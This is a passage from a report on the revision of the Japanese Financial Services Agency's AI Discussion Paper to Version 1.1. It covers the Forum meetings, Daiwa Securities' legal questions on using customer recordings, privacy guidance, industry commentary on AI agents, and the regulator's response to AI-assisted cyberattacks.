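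Fukuoka and Yamamoto also say that the advice to match safeguards to risk can be hard to apply. Banks usually measure risk with probabilities drawn from past data, but little such data exists for new uses of AI, so firms may have to sort risks into broad categories by judgement. Officials heard the same from industry, and noted in slides for the Forum's December meeting that methods of assessing AI risk were not yet established and that many companies had made little progress with them.

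One Asia Lawyers' *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the country's general AI law. Only one of the law's 28 articles in substance addresses companies, and the law has no penalties. The firm still thinks companies would be wrong to assume they need do nothing, because official guidelines fill the gaps and shape what businesses are expected to do. The argument concerns government-wide guidelines, but a bank's lawyers could easily apply it to a paper by the bank's own supervisor.

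### Four meetings instead of seven

The FSA had planned seven meetings, about one a month. It held four before the Forum ended in December 2025.

| Meeting | Planned for | Held on | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 June | 18 June | Overview |
| Second | Late July or early August | 18 September | Data |
| Third | August | 5 November | Personal data and services for customers |
| Fourth | September | 23 December | AI governance |
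| Fifth and sixth | October and November | Not held | – |
| Seventh | December | Not held | Points for revising the Paper |

The FSA therefore revised the Paper without the planned public session on what to change. Neither cybersecurity nor model risk management, two of the four subjects on which firms most wanted clarity, had its own meeting. Threats to the financial system as a whole, such as herding, had none either, although officials had listed them as a possible subject in June.

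The presenters varied with the subject, as planned, but executives from Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group and the insurer Tokio Marine sat on all four panels, and one from Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group sat on three. The panels therefore favoured very large firms, which can afford in-house lawyers and data specialists.

Some participants wanted firmer guidance. According to officials' slides for the November meeting, one reason given for slow progress was that firms did not know what risk management was appropriate and felt someone needed to write guidelines.

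### Daiwa Securities' four questions

Daiwa Securities, a large brokerage, brought the most precise legal questions to the first meeting. It wanted to transcribe recorded conversations with customers and have generative AI summarise them. It also wanted to train a model on the transcripts to suggest products to sales staff, and to look for signs of cognitive decline in customers. Eventually, AI might recommend products to customers directly. Daiwa identified four legal obstacles, and the FSA took up three of them in Version 1.1.

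The AI Discussion Paper did not address the obstacle of sensitive personal data. The guidelines on personal data in finance generally forbid firms to use such data, which can include an illness a customer mentions during a call. Daiwa complained that firms in other industries faced no such ban, and that it had to spend time and money on legal analysis. It suggested stating in the guidelines that uses like its own fell within the exceptions.

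The FSA did not say whether they did. It mentioned a possible change to the privacy law that would let organisations collect sensitive data without consent if they used it only for statistics and similar general results, and said it would consider what to do if the change became law. The change might help Daiwa train a model, but it would probably not cover a summary of one customer's call or a warning about one customer's memory, because those results concern an identifiable person.

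The next obstacle was that a recording might contain inside information that could move a share price, such as a customer's mention of an unannounced merger. The rules of the Japan Securities Dealers Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, require a brokerage to keep such information from departments that do not need it. Daiwa wanted to give a few analysts access to the transcripts, which it thought were extremely unlikely to contain inside information. It could not rule this out, however, and suggested that the association add examples to its guidance.

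The FSA replied that giving analysts access does not automatically make a firm's controls inadequate. Their adequacy depends on the facts, and the firm must first specify for what purpose it will use the data and how it will protect it. The agency pointed to the association's existing guidance and to established practice. It did not forbid Daiwa's plan outright, but it also did not specify which controls would be enough.

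Daiwa got its clearest answer on the firewall rule, which generally prohibits a securities firm from exchanging non-public information with its parent or subsidiaries. Daiwa had a subsidiary that built computer systems, but the subsidiary would need recordings of customers' conversations to develop a model from them. Daiwa therefore gave it such work only for models used in internal management, although it could hire an unrelated company to develop the others. The rule has an exception for the "maintenance and management" of computer systems, and Daiwa asked the FSA to confirm that the exception covered development.

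The FSA confirmed that the exception applies, provided the firm takes effective steps to stop non-public information from leaking out of the department that looks after the systems. Firms do not necessarily have to remove that information from the recordings first. The FSA added that it had long interpreted the exception this way. A major brokerage had been avoiding its own subsidiary because of a restriction that, in the regulator's view, did not exist. This is good evidence for firms' claim that unclear rules were holding them back, although it is only one case.

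Finally, Daiwa asked when an AI system's words to a customer become solicitation or advertising. Securities firms have special duties when they solicit customers, and Daiwa also has to apply its own standards for whom it may approach and how it reviews advertisements. The FSA answered that the general definition of solicitation, an act directed at a particular person to draw them into a financial transaction, also applies to AI, and that it would judge each case on its facts. Once firms' plans were clearer, it might consider how strongly the AI influences investors and how closely sales staff are involved. It did not address the review of advertisements.

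Under this definition, an AI that urges a particular customer to buy a particular fund is very probably soliciting, while one that explains how to change an address is not. The difficult cases fall in between, such as when a customer asks for the three funds with the lowest fees and the AI lists them with a link to buy.

FSA staff wrote in March 2026 that they expected interpretations to develop as firms identified concrete uses and examined the issues in depth. This is reasonable for a regulator that does not want to rule on hypothetical products, but it creates a deadlock, because a cautious firm may want the interpretation before it pays to develop the product. Daiwa received only one firm answer even though it had described its plans in some detail.

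### Other guidance in Version 1.1

Firms had also asked in the 2024 survey how the privacy law applied to AI. Version 1.1 has answers to their four main questions. The FSA attributes these answers to unnamed experts at the Forum. A lawyer from the Kataoka law office had spoken on the subject at the November meeting.

- When a firm trains a model on customer data, it may not always have to name training as a purpose for which it uses the data. The experts reasoned from official guidance on turning personal data into statistics. When it uses the finished model, what matters is whether customers could reasonably expect that use.
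- When staff type customer data into an AI service, the firm must supervise the provider as a contractor that handles personal data. It should check that the provider will not train on the data without instructions.
- When a firm hires an outside developer and hands over personal data, it must supervise the developer properly.
- When a service runs on servers abroad, the rule on transfers to foreign third parties depends on where the provider is located, not the server. The server's location still matters for security and for some checks on the provider.

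These answers are more useful than anything on personal data in Version 1.0. But they are experts' views, and the first answer depends on the circumstances, so a firm could not treat them as rulings by the Personal Information Protection Commission.

For services to customers, the FSA collected precautions that firms had described at the Forum. A firm could block phrases such as promises of certain profit, or pause a conversation until the customer confirmed that they understood. It could check sales data to see whether the AI favoured certain products, and have outsiders review how the AI chose them. The FSA still writes that the document does not contain "monitoring viewpoints". Yet it uses the same Japanese word for "viewpoints", *mesen*, when it observes that common viewpoints on these precautions are emerging. It also says it will refer to the examples when firms ask for advice, so a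 firm that consults the agency can expect questions about them.

The Paper did not bring a surge in total enquiries to the Fintech Support Desk. The running total rose by 223, from 2,380 in December 2024 to 2,603 a year later, slightly less than the average annual increase in earlier years. Enquiries about AI could still have risen while others fell, because the total covers all subjects.

The FSA also updated its account of AI rules abroad and repeated that it would take part in international rule-making. These steps partly answer Meiji Yasuda's request. The FSA again invited comments by email in its English notice of the revision.

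### Commentary on Version 1.1

In April 2026, the Daiwa Institute of Research compared Version 1.1 with developments abroad. In *The Shape of AI Regulation in Finance*, Tani (2026) identifies the precautions for customer services and the FSA's answers to firms' legal questions as main points of the revision. The institute belongs to the same group as Daiwa Securities, whose questions prompted several of those answers.

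In an article on asset management, the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, part of an insurance group, argues that the FSA's interest had moved from whether firms use AI to how well they control it. The new material on precautions gives this some support. But the FSA had already coupled encouragement with risk management in Version 1.0, and the revision kept the warning about the risk of not taking action.

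The institute's more important criticism concerns AI agents. Its *Regulation of Financial Products in the Age of AI* (July 2026) starts from the fact that Japan's rules on selling investments developed around people who recommend and explain products. If an agent both chose and bought an investment, it would be unclear how the firm should check that the product suits the customer, who has to explain it, and who is responsible for a loss. It would also be harder to distinguish advising customers from managing their money, which Japanese law treats as different businesses. The institute opposes uniform restrictions on AI. It would adapt the supervisory guidelines and the principles on putting customers first, and it wants supervisors to be able to examine the algorithms behind recommendations.

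Kashiwamura (2026), in *Can AI Agents Carry Out Asset Management?*, describes an AI agent service that the American online broker Public launched in late March 2026. Investors describe a strategy in words, and the AI watches the market and trades when the conditions are met, without asking them to approve each trade. In Japan, by contrast, most financial firms still keep a person between the AI and the customer. Kashiwamura concludes that the real work on Japan's rules is only beginning. Version 1.1 of the FSA's paper discusses agents, but its legal discussion covers only AI that makes recommendations, not AI that trades.

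### The FSA's next steps

Within two months of the revision, the agency was dealing with a more urgent problem, AI-assisted cyberattacks. On 24 April 2026, Satsuki Katayama, the minister for finance and financial services, met the central bank governor and the heads of the three largest banks to discuss them. In remarks published by the FSA (2026), she called the threat a present crisis. She said financial systems are closely connected and work in real time, so an attack on one could quickly unsettle markets and public confidence.

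The immediate concern was Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic that could speed up the search for weaknesses in software. On 12 May, Katayama announced a working group of 36 organisations, as Okasaka (2026) reported for Reuters in *Japan’s bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*. That month the FSA and the Bank of Japan also asked financial institutions to take short-term measures against such threats, according to Kashiwamura (2026) in *Can Financial Institutions Stop AI Attacks with AI?*. The Paper had only offered subjects for discussion, while this was a direct request for action, but it concerned defence against AI rather than how firms should use it.

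In Version 1.1, the FSA also responded to the small institutions' complaint by announcing a trial, funded from the 2025 supplementary budget, to develop generative AI services for regional institutions. Possible services include answering customers' questions from a bank's documents and helping staff review a company's accounts. Claw Times, citing *The Japan Times*, reports that the agency commissioned the Financial Data Utilizing Association, an industry body that had presented at the Forum's second meeting, to build a conversational agent. More than 100 regional institutions could benefit. The FSA plans to check whether the trial services comply with the law and share the results as guidance. This may give small banks a worked example of a lawful chatbot, which neither version of the Paper includes.
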